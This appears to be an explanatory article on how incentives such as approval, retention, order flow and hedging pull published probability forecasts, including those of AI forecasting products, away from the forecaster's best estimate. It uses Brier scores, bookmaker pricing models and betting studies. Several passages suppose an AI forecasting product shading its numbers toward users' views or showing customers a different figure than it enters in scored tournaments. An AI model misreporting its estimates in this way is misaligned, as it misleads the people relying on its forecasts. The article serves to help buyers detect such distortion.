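# How rewards for order flow, retention or hedging distort AI forecasts and ratings

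## Find out what the number is rewarded for

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1. Weather services issue such forecasts, and bookmakers' odds imply them. So do prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Companies now also sell forecasts produced by language models. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that these systems match or outperform the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions.

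Suppose a forecasting company's best estimate is that a bill has a 60% chance of passing parliament this year, while its customers believe, on average, that the chance is 80%. A company rewarded for accuracy should publish 60%, but one that depends on its customers' bets, subscriptions or goodwill may earn more by publishing a different number. A reader who sees only the published figure can't tell whether it is the company's best estimate.

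### What 60% means

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes a forecaster who gives Denver a 30% chance of rain today. The number expresses the forecaster's degree of belief, given the information available at the time. So the bill can fail without contradicting a 60% forecast that it would pass, and one outcome proves very little about whether the forecast was good.

A long series of forecasts proves more. Collect every event to which the forecaster gave about 60% and count how many happened. If about 60 in 100 did, and the same holds at 10%, 30% and 90%, the forecaster has good calibration: the stated probabilities agree with the frequencies. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published an early check of this kind. As Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, reported for 85 rain forecasts, rain followed 7% of the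 time when the forecast was below 20%, but only 50% of the time when the forecast was 80% or more. The forecaster was far too confident at the top of the scale. (Spread over five classes, 85 forecasts leave few cases in each, so the exact percentages are loose.)

Calibration is a fairly low bar. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. *Calibration in Context* (2026) therefore expresses a forecaster's average penalty as miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't), plus the uncertainty in the events themselves.

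The split between calibration and discrimination matters when looking for distorted forecasts, because a calibration check alone can miss them. Suppose a publisher regularly turns 60% into 70% to please its customers. Its "70%" events will then happen about 60% of the time, and a calibration check will catch the distortion. But suppose it also turns 80% into 70% on an equal number of questions where customers lean the other way. Its "70%" events will then happen about 70% of the time, so the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated and the distortion will only worsen the discrimination term.

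### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Brier worried in 1950 that a forecaster who knows the grading scheme can game it, and may end up forecasting "something other than what he thinks will occur." He proposed grading by squared error. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the Brier score for a yes-or-no event as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

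To see why honesty wins, let p be what the forecaster believes and r what the forecaster reports. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the penalty is r². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster can't do anything about the first term on the right, which depends only on the belief. The second term is zero when r = p and positive everywhere else. So reporting r instead of p costs exactly (r − p)², the same quantity that *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives as the Brier score's measure of divergence. For the bill, with p at 60%:

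| Report | Penalty if the bill passes | Penalty if it fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Statisticians call a grading method a proper scoring rule if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

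The table also shows a weakness. Moving the forecast by ten points raises the expected penalty by only 0.01, while the penalty on a single question differs by 0.40 depending on whether the bill passes. A publisher that gains even slightly from such a move gives up little accuracy by making it, and nobody will see the loss in a handful of questions.

Many common grades are worse. "Percent correct" checks only which side of 50% a forecast fell on, as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) points out, so 60% and 80% get the same mark and the company is free to publish either. It also depends heavily on how hard the questions were. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise isn't impressive.

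Two vendors' Brier scores can be compared only if both use the same scale. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure for a yes-or-no question. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time. On the modern scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

### Odds, overround and order flow

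A bookmaker's decimal odds are the number by which a winning bet multiplies the stake, so £10 at odds of 1.4 returns £14. The implied probability is one divided by the odds, here 71%. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.4 on the bill passing and 3 on it failing, the example odds in *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020). The implied probabilities are 71% and 33%, which total about 105%. The extra 5 points are the overround, the bookmaker's margin.

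Overrounds vary a good deal. *At odds with reality?* (2006), a study of the industry by the economics consultancy Oxera, compared odds on which team would win a World Cup group. It found an overround of 11.5% at a high-street bookmaker and 3.3% on a betting exchange, which matches customers with one another. The margin explains only part of the gap between the bill's price and the forecaster's belief. Dividing 71 by 105 gives about 68%, still well above the 60% that the forecaster believes.

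Order flow is the direction and size of customers' trades. If customers buy 70 contracts on the bill and sell 30, the volume is 100 and the order flow is +40. The sign of each trade depends on whether the person who started it was buying or selling. *Order flow and exchange rate dynamics* explains that in a dealer market, the dealers absorb this imbalance and earn compensation for doing so. On some markets, outsiders can observe order flow. Dubach (2026), in *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, matched 24.5 million trade reports from the prediction market Polymarket to the blockchain record of their settlement, and the reported side was correct in every one. The equivalent for an AI product is its users' reactions to a published number (clicks, complaints, cancellations), but that record normally stays inside the company.

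Order flow carries information as well as opinion. Over four months in 1996, the dollar's rates against the yen and the deutschmark moved closely with cumulative order flow, which suggests that the flow wasn't all noise. But the *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found higher (worse) Brier scores in markets with more "toxic" order flow, meaning flow that looks like informed traders profiting from less informed ones. This is a correlation across markets, and harder questions may attract that kind of trading. Heavy buying doesn't guarantee that the price has become more accurate.

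### Estimates and quotes

An estimate is the probability that the forecaster believes an event has. A quote is a probability or price that the publisher chooses for its effect on customers or on the publisher's own exposure. Drift is the systematic gap that the reward creates between the published number and the best estimate.

Meteorologists made much the same distinction decades ago. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's judgment) from quality (the forecast matches what happened) and value (the forecast helps someone decide). A quote can score respectably on quality and still fail on consistency. The company's published 68% for the bill may well score better than a rival's honest estimate of 85%, even though the company is withholding its own best estimate.

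A firm may hold a good estimate and publish something else, and in betting this is close to the normal business model. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (Zhu, Soen and colleagues, 2024) treats a bookmaker's belief and its posted price as separate quantities, and proves that maximizing profit and eliciting information are incompatible goals. In the paper's model, a bookmaker who charges no overround expects a profit only at a price strictly between its own belief and the customers' average belief. For the bill, that means a price between 60% and 80%, and posting the honest estimate of exactly 60% brings an expected profit of zero. The proof assumes that customers size their bets by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Real customers are less consistent, but the separation of belief from price doesn't depend on that assumption.

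A bookmaker can even set odds without estimating the probability. Say £80 of every £100 is bet on the bill passing and £20 on it failing. At odds of 1.2 and 4.8, the bookmaker pays out £96 whichever way the vote goes and keeps £4, which is called a balanced book. The odds on passing imply an 83% chance, but that figure comes only from how customers split their money. Oxera says this approach needs no real predictive power, although in practice bookmakers probably start from a judgment and then follow the bets.

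Estimates and quotes are hard to tell apart when a number moves after customers react. Suppose the company goes from 60% to 65%. If it moved because heavy buying suggests that somebody has counted the votes, 65% is its new estimate. But if it has already weighed what the buyers might know, still believes 60%, and moves only to even out its bets, 65% is a quote. The published series looks the same in both cases because only the reason for the move differs, so the next step is to find out what the number is rewarded for.

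### Rewards to look for

The simplest reward is for accuracy. The publisher does better under a proper scoring rule when its numbers are closer to the outcomes, so its best report for the bill is 60%.

Trading profit rewards accuracy only imperfectly. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) give a case in which the true probability is 60%, a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and a forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market is, yet earns an average of 10 cents per contract by buying at 50 cents. They also cite a leaderboard of AI trading agents on which several were more accurate than the market, yet every one lost money. A company's trading returns are therefore weak evidence of how accurate its published probabilities are.

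A publisher rewarded for balanced reactions benefits when customers split evenly around its number. The original example is a bookmaker's balanced book, in which bets on the two sides offset each other. Something similar could happen with an AI product if its managers tuned forecasts on contested topics until both camps complained equally. This is an inference from betting, and there are few published measurements of the effect in commercial forecasting products.

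A publisher rewarded for retention or approval gains when users stay, pay or press the thumbs-up button. Users who think an event is 80% likely may like a forecast of 75% better than one of 60% because it is closer to their own view. The reward can also enter before a product launches, through preference training, in which developers adjust a language model toward answers that people prefer or that a model of their choices predicts they would prefer.

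A publisher rewarded for limiting its exposure tries to avoid large losses, which need not move its number toward its customers' views. Bookmakers, for example, worry about bettors with inside information. Oxera cites the economist H. S. Shin's result that a bookmaker guarding against them should set the ratio of two prices to the square root of the ratio of the two probabilities. For the bill, 60 to 40 becomes roughly 55 to 45. So a bookmaker with a 60% estimate may have one reason to publish a higher number and another to publish a lower one. A company that fears blame for a confident miss has a similar reason to stay near 50%, though applying bookmaking to AI products is again an analogy.

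### Where to find out which reward applies

What a forecast is rewarded for depends partly on who pays for it. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charged Alexander $8 in credits for a five-minute forecast that US respiratory infections had a 7% chance of halving by 2040. Preseen, which says it has made large profits on the prediction market Kalshi, gave 8.8%, and a human expert said 5 to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but AI forecasters usually build on the same few general-purpose models, so it is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. A customer who asks about 2040 can't check the answer for fourteen years. Until then, the customer's satisfaction is the only feedback the seller gets on that question, whatever the seller intends. A firm that bets its own money has a stronger reason to make a good estimate, but it may also have a reason to keep that estimate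 private until it has traded.

The next thing to check is the training signal. Mantic, another forecasting company, has disclosed its signal in unusual detail in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026). It trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", rewarded it with the Brier score on real outcomes, and tested it on unseen Metaculus questions. The score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mantic's reward is clearly for accuracy, because it disclosed the scoring rule, the outcomes and the test. However, *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) warns that training on the Brier score can harm calibration in practice, even though the true probability minimizes the expected score.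 A company can also adjust the model's number before displaying it. If a vendor describes its training only as "human feedback" or "user preference", it is reasonable to assume an approval reward until the vendor shows otherwise.

The dashboard is harder to see from outside, but a buyer can ask which metrics the product team reviews each week. Brier scores on resolved questions point to accuracy. Renewals and session length point to retention, and the largest possible loss points to exposure. A team that tracks several of these should be able to say which takes priority when they conflict.

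The last thing to check is whether anyone scores the forecasts after the event. Metaculus does this in public. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first win by an AI in the site's seasonal cup. In a separate contest, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These results show that good estimates exist, but they cover only the numbers that the companies entered. A company could enter its estimate of 60% in the tournament and show its customers 70%. It is therefore worth asking for a dated log of the forecasts that paying users saw, scored against what happened.

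## Work out which way the reward pushes the number

A buyer who knows which reward a publisher works under can use fairly simple algebra to work out which way the reward pushes the number and roughly how far. The bookmaker is the best-understood case, because Zhu and colleagues solved for the price that earns a bookmaker the most. In the earlier example of the bill, the company's estimate is 60% and its customers believe, on average, 80%.

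### The price that earns a bookmaker the most

Zhu and colleagues assume that customers bet by the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, 2012). If a customer believes the probability is p, and a contract that pays £1 costs £a, she stakes a share (p − a)/(1 − a) of her wealth. So a customer with £100 who gives the bill an 80% chance stakes £50 when the contract costs 60p, about £31 when it costs 71p, and nothing when it costs 80p. Above 80p, she bets against the bill.

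Now take the bookmaker's side. Suppose there is no overround, so that a bet against the bill costs 1 − a. From a customer with £1 and belief p, the bookmaker gains (a − p)/a if the bill passes and (p − a)/(1 − a) if it fails, where a negative gain is a loss. The same two expressions hold whichever side the customer took. Both are straight-line functions of p, so for a whole crowd only the mean belief m matters. A bookmaker who gives the bill a probability g therefore expects a profit of

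g(a − m)/a + (1 − g)(m − a)/(1 − a) = −(a − g)(a − m)/(a(1 − a)).

The right-hand side is the paper's formula, and it shows why only a price between g and m earns a profit.

A book is balanced when the bookmaker gains the same amount whichever way the vote goes. The two gains have opposite signs unless a = m, where both are zero, so the balanced price is the customers' mean belief, whatever g is. A bookmaker earns nothing at this price, so balancing is profitable only with an added overround.

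For the most profitable price, it helps to rewrite the expected profit as 1 − gm/a − (1 − g)(1 − m)/(1 − a). Setting its derivative to zero gives

(a/(1 − a))² = (g/(1 − g)) × (m/(1 − m)).

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Its logarithm is the log-odds, a scale on which equal steps are equal changes in the strength of evidence. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the best price is exactly halfway between g and m in log-odds. Zhu and colleagues write the same price as √(gm)/(√(gm) + √((1 − g)(1 − m))).

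For the bill, the two ratios are 1.5 and 4. Their product is 6, whose square root is about 2.45, and 2.45/3.45 is 71%. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for all three prices, with gains per £100 of customers' wealth. The last column is the extra expected Brier penalty, (a − 0.60)², if the company's estimate is right.

| Price | Gain if the bill passes | Gain if it fails | Expected gain | Brier cost |
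|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (estimate) | −£33.3 | +£50.0 | £0 | 0 |
| 71% (most profit) | −£12.7 | +£31.0 | +£4.8 | 0.012 |
| 80% (balance) | £0 | £0 | £0 | 0.040 |

At the most profitable price, the bookmaker loses money if the bill passes, which it thinks is the more likely result. It is betting that its customers are wrong, and it profits from such bets over many events. The balanced price removes both the risk and the profit, and it is the least accurate of the three. We would need betting data to know whether real bookmakers balance their books or take positions.

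In a simulation with 100,000 Kelly bettors, where the bookmaker could also charge an overround, Zhu and colleagues compared their pricing method with a simple balancing rule that raised the price of whichever side had attracted more money. The profit that balancing gave up, measured against the best fixed prices, was more than ten times as large and still growing at the end. (Their balancing rule is crude, and a professional might do better.)

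A bookmaker can infer m from order flow without surveying its customers. If it knows roughly how much money a customer has, it can work out her belief from the size of her Kelly bet. For example, a Kelly bettor who stakes 31% of her wealth at 71p must believe the probability is about 80%. In a second simulation, a bookmaker with a belief of 50% learned the crowd's mean this way and settled on a price between that mean and its own belief. With the same crowd, an automated market maker of the kind that prediction markets use settled near the crowd's mean.

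The halfway rule assumes that there is one bookmaker, with no competitor to undercut it, and that customers' wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. If richer customers think the bill is more likely to pass, m should be the average belief weighted by wealth. The rule also assumes that customers follow the Kelly rule, though few people would stake 31% of everything they own on a parliamentary vote. If every customer stakes half the Kelly amount, the profit at every price halves and the best price stays the same. But if every customer bets a flat £10, the calculation is different and the best price might not be halfway.

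### A divided crowd and an overround

A bookmaker that agrees with its customers on average can profit from moving the price only if there is an overround. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, half of the customers hold beliefs spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the other half between 15% and 35%. The crowd's mean belief and the bookmaker's own belief are both 50%, yet the most profitable prices are 70.7% for the event and 63.4% against it.

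The two prices add up to 134%. Only customers who put the probability above 70.7% or below 36.6% bet at those prices, so the bookmaker is setting prices for the two extremes, and customers in between don't affect them. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the bookmaker's profit rises as beliefs spread out, even if the mean belief doesn't change.

Somebody who takes 70.7% for a probability will be 21 points out. Dividing it by the total of 134% gives 52.7%, which is less than three points out. The paper counts this as a failure too, because the normalized price still misses the common belief, but the error is small beside the 11-point drift in the bill's price. Margins this large are also unlikely in practice, since an overround of 34% is about three times what Oxera found at a high-street bookmaker, and the model has no rival firm to push it down.

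Another result from the same paper is more widely useful. When customers' beliefs cover the whole range from 0 to 1, the bookmaker's own belief must lie between one minus the price against the event and the price for it. In the example, that is a wide range, from 37% to 71%.

### Mixing accuracy with approval

Bookmaking theory doesn't cover a company that sells forecasts and takes no bets. If such a company also cares about something besides accuracy, a natural way to model this is to add a term to the Brier score. The formulas below for approval, suspense and rival camps illustrate that method. They are not findings from the literature, and their weights are made up.

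Start with approval. Publishing r when the estimate is p costs (r − p)² in expected Brier score. Suppose the company also loses λ(r − m)² because users who believe m dislike a number far from their own. The total loss is smallest at

r = (p + λm)/(1 + λ),

a weighted average of the estimate and the users' belief. With λ = 0.5, the company publishes 67% for the bill, at a Brier cost of 0.004. With λ = 1 it publishes 70%, at a cost of 0.01. The push is always toward the users, and it grows with the disagreement. If the company can tailor the number to each user, m becomes that user's own view, and two people who ask about the same bill get different answers: with λ = 0.5, a user at 80% sees 67% and a user at 30% sees 50%.

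This result depends on the choice to square the penalty. Squaring makes the penalty for small disagreements tiny, so the company never goes all the way to the user's number. If users' annoyance instead rises in proportion to the gap, the extra loss is λ times the distance between r and m. The company then moves its forecast λ/2 toward the user's number, or all the way if the gap is smaller than that. With λ = 0.1, the shift is five points, so the forecast for the bill moves to 65%, compared with 62% under the squared penalty. Any user whose view is within five points of the company's estimate gets their own number back as the forecast. An approval reward of this kind would be hard to notice on questions where users are nearly right.

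### Suspense and rival camps

A publisher that lives on repeat visits may prefer a close race to a settled one. The quantity r(1 − r) is a convenient measure of how open a question looks, because it peaks at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Add a reward of κr(1 − r) to the Brier score and the best number to publish is

r = (p + κ/2)/(1 + κ).

With κ = 0.5, an estimate of 90% becomes 77%, an estimate of 10% becomes 23%, and the bill's 60% becomes 57%. The publisher behaves as though every user believed 50%. This matches the approval formula with m set to one half, because κr(1 − r) equals a constant minus κ(r − ½)².

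Approval and suspense can push the same forecast in opposite directions. For the bill, approval pushes the number up toward 80% and suspense pushes it down toward 50%. A company that earns from both could publish a number close to its estimate by accident, but would publish one far from its estimate on the next question if both rewards pushed the same way.

The distortion is worse when the company tries to balance rival camps, because its own estimate then has no effect on the number it publishes, as with the bookmaker's balanced price. Suppose the bill's supporters put its chances at 90%, its opponents put them at 40%, and the company wants to annoy both camps equally. If each camp's annoyance depends on how far the published number is from its own, the company has to publish the midpoint, 65%. While the company's estimate is 60%, this raises its expected Brier score by only 0.0025. But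 if it learns that several members of the governing party will vote against the bill, its estimate might fall to 20%. If the camps haven't heard the news, the company still publishes 65%, and the increase is 0.2025.

People can also exploit the rule by misstating their beliefs. If the opponents claim to believe 20% when they believe 40%, the midpoint falls by ten points. The model assumes that the company aims only for equal annoyance. A company that also gave accuracy some weight would publish a forecast between its own estimate and the midpoint, and that forecast would at least respond to news.

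### A forecaster with money on the event

"Hedging" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) recounts that meteorologists use it for any gap between what forecasters believe and what they issue. In finance, it means offsetting a possible loss with something that pays out when the loss occurs. Forecasters paid by a scoring rule can hedge in the financial sense by shifting the forecast away from their belief, which is also hedging in the meteorologists' sense.

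The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes the forecaster cares only about the average payment, but most people also care about risk. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and earns 100 × (1 − the squared error). An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer it.

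*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) adds the other factor, money the expert already stands to gain or lose on the event. It examines lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways to elicit a probability. All three yield the probability she actually believes if an extra pound is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. If it isn't, and she also has a stake in the event, all three can yield a different one. With a scoring rule, risk aversion alone is enough to distort her report, although without a stake the distortion fades as the payments shrink toward zero.

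Suppose the forecaster values a gamble at its average payoff minus half her risk weight times the variance, a common textbook shortcut, and that her risk weight is 0.5. The score pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the bill passes and 1 − r² if it fails. She also holds a contract that pays 1 if the bill passes. Her total payoff is therefore 2r higher if the bill passes than if it fails.

For a yes-or-no event, the variance is p(1 − p) times the square of that difference, or 4p(1 − p)r². A quarter of it counts against her. Leaving out the terms that don't involve r, she maximizes

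−(r − p)² − p(1 − p)r², which gives r = p/(1 + p(1 − p)).

With a belief of 60%, the report is 0.60/1.24, or 48%. (The "half" in the objective matters. If she subtracted the full 0.5 times the variance, the report would be 41%.)

The low report works as insurance. If she honestly reported 60%, she would end up with 1.84 if the bill passes and 0.64 if it fails. Reporting 48% changes these to about 1.73 and 0.77, so she gives up a little in the outcome where she is already well off to get more in the other. This worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.013. Without the contract she would report 58%, slightly closer to 50% than her honest forecast. If her contract paid out on the bill failing, she would report 68%.

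This runs against the usual suspicion that people talk up what they own. The difference comes from assuming that her forecast affects neither the vote nor the value of her contract. If a high forecast would lead readers to bid up the contract, and she could sell to them, she would have a reason to exaggerate upward. So a buyer of forecasts who learns that a forecaster holds a position knows that it pushes the forecast, but needs to know whether the forecast can move the market before guessing which way.

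Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested the insurance effect on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Participants reported probabilities for events such as the total of two ten-sided dice falling in a particular range, so the experimenters knew the true probabilities. The scoring rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, and some groups also got a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Participants offered a bonus reported lower probabilities for likely events than those without one, and the larger bonus lowered them more. Reports for the least likely events did not obviously differ.

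The reports were biased in the direction the theory predicted, but not by the predicted amount. The theory predicted that people with the large bonus would report too low a probability for every event, and they didn't. So 48% is probably too strong a prediction for a real forecaster with a stake of this relative size. Bigger payments for accuracy may not fix the problem, since multiplying the scoring payments by ten made the reports more biased. Participants who received a flat fee gave noisier but less biased answers.

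### A forecaster who can trade or sway a decision

The stake in these examples was fixed in advance, but a company that publishes forecasts and also trades on a prediction market chooses its own. Armantier and Treich prove that, for a range of beliefs, a risk-averse forecaster who can bet on the event will report the market price.

She buys contracts until moving another pound from one outcome to the other at the market's rate no longer helps her. Changing her report also moves money between the outcomes, at a rate set by the report. If that rate differed from the market's, she could gain by moving money one way through the report and back through the market, so she adjusts the report until the two rates match.

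The size of her bet then reflects her belief. With the same risk weight of 0.5 and a market price of 50%, she bets 0.20 if her belief is 55% and 0.42 if it is 60%, and she publishes 50% in both cases. The participants in Burkina Faso did this only partly. They bet more on likely events while lowering their forecasts, but the forecasts still rose with the true probability. Even so, published numbers that stay close to the market are weak evidence that a trading firm agrees with the market.

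A forecaster may also have a stake in what the reader does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a company whose manager acts on an expert's forecast, where the expert prefers some actions to others. Ordinary scoring rules then leave the expert with a reason to misreport. In this case, the forecast can jump instead of shifting gradually. Suppose a forecasting company believes a bill has a 60% chance of passing, and a client will buy its lobbying services only if the published chance is at least 70%. Publishing 70% worsens the company's expected Brier score by 0.01. If the sale matters more to the company than that, it publishes 70%, and otherwise it publishes an honest 60%. A number in between would worsen its score without winning the sale. Forecasts that cluster just above a number that triggers a purchase would fit this pattern.

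The next table shows how each reward affects three estimates. Customers believe 80%, the camps are at 90% and 40%, and λ, κ and the risk weight are all 0.5.

| Reward | Estimate 20% | Estimate 60% | Estimate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker's profit, no overround | 50% | 71% | 86% |
| Balanced book | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy and approval | 40% | 67% | 87% |
| Accuracy and suspense | 30% | 57% | 77% |
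| Equal annoyance of two camps | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy, risk-averse, no stake | 24% | 58% | 87% |
| Accuracy, risk-averse, paid if it happens | 17% | 48% | 83% |

You can't identify the reward from a single published number. When the estimate is 90%, approval and plain risk aversion both produce 87%. When the estimate is 20%, approval produces 40% and risk aversion produces 24%.

### If the customers are right

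Following customers doesn't always make a forecast less accurate, because they sometimes know more than the publisher. Suppose the bill's true chance of passing is 80%, as customers believe on average, and the company's honest estimate of 60% is wrong. Then the balanced price is exactly right, the profit-maximizing price of 71% adds 0.008 to the expected Brier score, and the honest estimate adds 0.04, making it the least accurate of the three.

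This argument supports balanced prices and explains how a market run by people with no opinion can still forecast well. It is weaker as a defense of a profit-seeking bookmaker. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, such a bookmaker expects to gain from moving its price only because it thinks the customers are wrong. If it came to trust them, it would raise its own estimate to 80%, all three prices would be the same, and the expected profit would be zero.

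"Right on average" has to hold for each question, not just across all of them. Suppose customers are 20 points too high on half of the questions and 20 points too low on the other half. Their average error is zero, but copying them worsens a publisher's expected Brier score by 0.04 on every question, because squared errors don't cancel.

More often, both sides know something. If the company is typically off by 10 points and its customers by 20, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend gives the customers one-fifth of the weight. The approval formula produces this blend when λ = 0.25, which cuts the average squared error from 0.010 to 0.008. With λ = 1 the error rises to 0.0125, which is worse than ignoring the customers. A company that has already used its customers' views in its estimate should set λ to zero, because moving further toward them would count the same information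 twice. An approval reward would produce the best blend only by luck, because it sets λ according to how much an annoyed customer costs the company rather than how much that customer knows.

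## Recover a probability from a bookmaker's odds

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.1875 on Aryna Sabalenka to beat Emma Raducanu at tennis, and 4.75 on Raducanu. *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026), a university lecture on betting markets, describes two ways of setting such odds. The first is to balance the book. A bookmaker who has taken €800 in bets on Sabalenka and €200 on Raducanu, and decides to pay out €950 whoever wins, divides €950 by the amount bet on each player. The second is to estimate each player's probability of winning and divide 1 minus the profit margin by that probability. If the estimate for Sabalenka is 80% and the margin is 5%, this gives the same odds, 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875 and 0.95/0.20 = 4.75.

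So a reader can't tell from the odds alone whether 80% is somebody's belief about the match or just the share of the money bet on Sabalenka. The reader has to know how the bookmaker sets odds before calculating a probability from them.

### What betting records show

The older view is that bookmakers balance the bets on each side. Whelan quotes Lyn Pankoff, who wrote in 1967 that the bookmaker's role "is primarily that of broker" and that bookmakers pass on bets to one another to avoid a lopsided book. Linda and Bill Woodland wrote in the *Journal of Finance* in 1994 that a bookmaker sets the price to balance the wagers, so that the commission doesn't depend on who wins. Bookmakers publish their odds but rarely how much money they take on each side, which made this view hard to check.

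Levitt's *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (2004) uses data on both prices and bets. According to Whelan, the data covered about 20,000 bets on American professional football, placed in an online "contest", a name used to get around gambling bans. These were spread bets, in which the bookmaker sets a number of points and a bet on the favorite pays only if the favorite wins by more than that. Both sides get the same odds, so a balanced book needs about half the money on each side. But in almost half of the games, at least two-thirds of the bets were on one side.

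A bookmaker with two-thirds of the money on one team has a large position. On the usual American terms, a customer risks $11 to win $10, so for every $100 bet, the bookmaker loses about $27 if the popular team wins and gains about $36 if it loses. If each team is equally likely to win, the expected gain is $4.55 per $100, the same as on a balanced book, but the bookmaker's actual result now depends on who wins each game.

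Levitt's explanation is that bookmakers predict games better than their customers do and exploit the customers' biases. Suppose the bookmaker moves the spread slightly against the popular team, so that bets on it win 48% of the time instead of 50%. With the same bets, the expected gain rises from $4.55 to $5.82. This is an example of shading, which means moving a price away from the bookmaker's own estimate to profit from customers' known leanings. The terms of the bet also limit shading, because a customer who wins more than 11 bets in 21, or 52.4%, makes money. If the unpopular side won more often than that, anyone could profit by always backing it. Unless the bookmaker can turn such customers away, the shading on a spread bet should stay within about 2.4 percentage points.

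*How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2003), the working-paper version, finds that the bookmaker's positions carry minimal risk over all the games together. If the lopsided bets in the example above were repeated over 256 independent games, the average gain would be $4.55 per game with a standard deviation of about $2, so a losing season would be unlikely. However, Levitt's evidence comes from one bookmaker and one season, and people who enter an online contest may not bet like everyone else.

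Illegal bookmakers in the 1990s took larger risks. Strumpf (2003), in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, studied the records of six operations in and around New York, most of which the Brooklyn district attorney's office had seized in arrests. The largest handled nearly $200 million in bets a year. It often won or lost $100,000 in a day on about $500,000 of bets, whereas a balanced book on the usual terms would have gained about $23,000 every day before expenses. The owners needed a reserve of about $750,000 to survive these swings, though they could have hedged them fairly cheaply. Smaller operations hedged only part of their positions.

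Strumpf also found that the bookmakers' prices mostly followed the legal market very closely, but that customers got worse odds on home-town teams. The larger bookmakers also charged individual customers more if their past bets showed strong loyalty to a team. New York Yankees fans paid an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet, which on an even game is about two percentage points of probability. This practice covered only a small share of the betting and added little to profits. Strumpf acknowledges that arrested bookmakers may be unusually reckless, but police tips often come from customers who have lost heavily, which would suggest that the arrested bookmakers are unusually successful.

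A German bookmaker's records are even harder to reconcile with balancing. Whelan describes a 2016 study by Flepp, Nüesch and Franck of bets on whether a soccer match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals, about the average. About 80% of the money was on "over" (most people prefer to root for goals). The bookmaker didn't adjust the odds to discourage those bets, and the average returns on "over" and "under" were equal.

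Suppose "over" and "under" are equally likely in a particular match, and a bookmaker with a 5% margin offers 1.90 on each. If customers stake €80 on "over" and €20 on "under", the bookmaker loses €52 when "over" wins and gains €62 when "under" wins. To make the same profit either way, it would have to offer 1.1875 on "over" and 4.75 on "under", the same odds as in the tennis match. A reader would then recover an 80% chance of "over", although the true chance is 50%. Anyone who noticed could bet on "under" at 4.75 and more than double their money on average. So a bookmaker can't keep balancing a biased crowd's stakes for long if it also accepts bets from better-informed bettors.

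The equal returns also mean that this bookmaker wasn't shading its odds on average, even though most of its customers bet the same way. Competition may be the reason, since customers can easily compare prices on such a standard bet. Levitt's and Strumpf's bookmakers did shade their odds, so lopsided betting alone doesn't show whether the odds are shaded.

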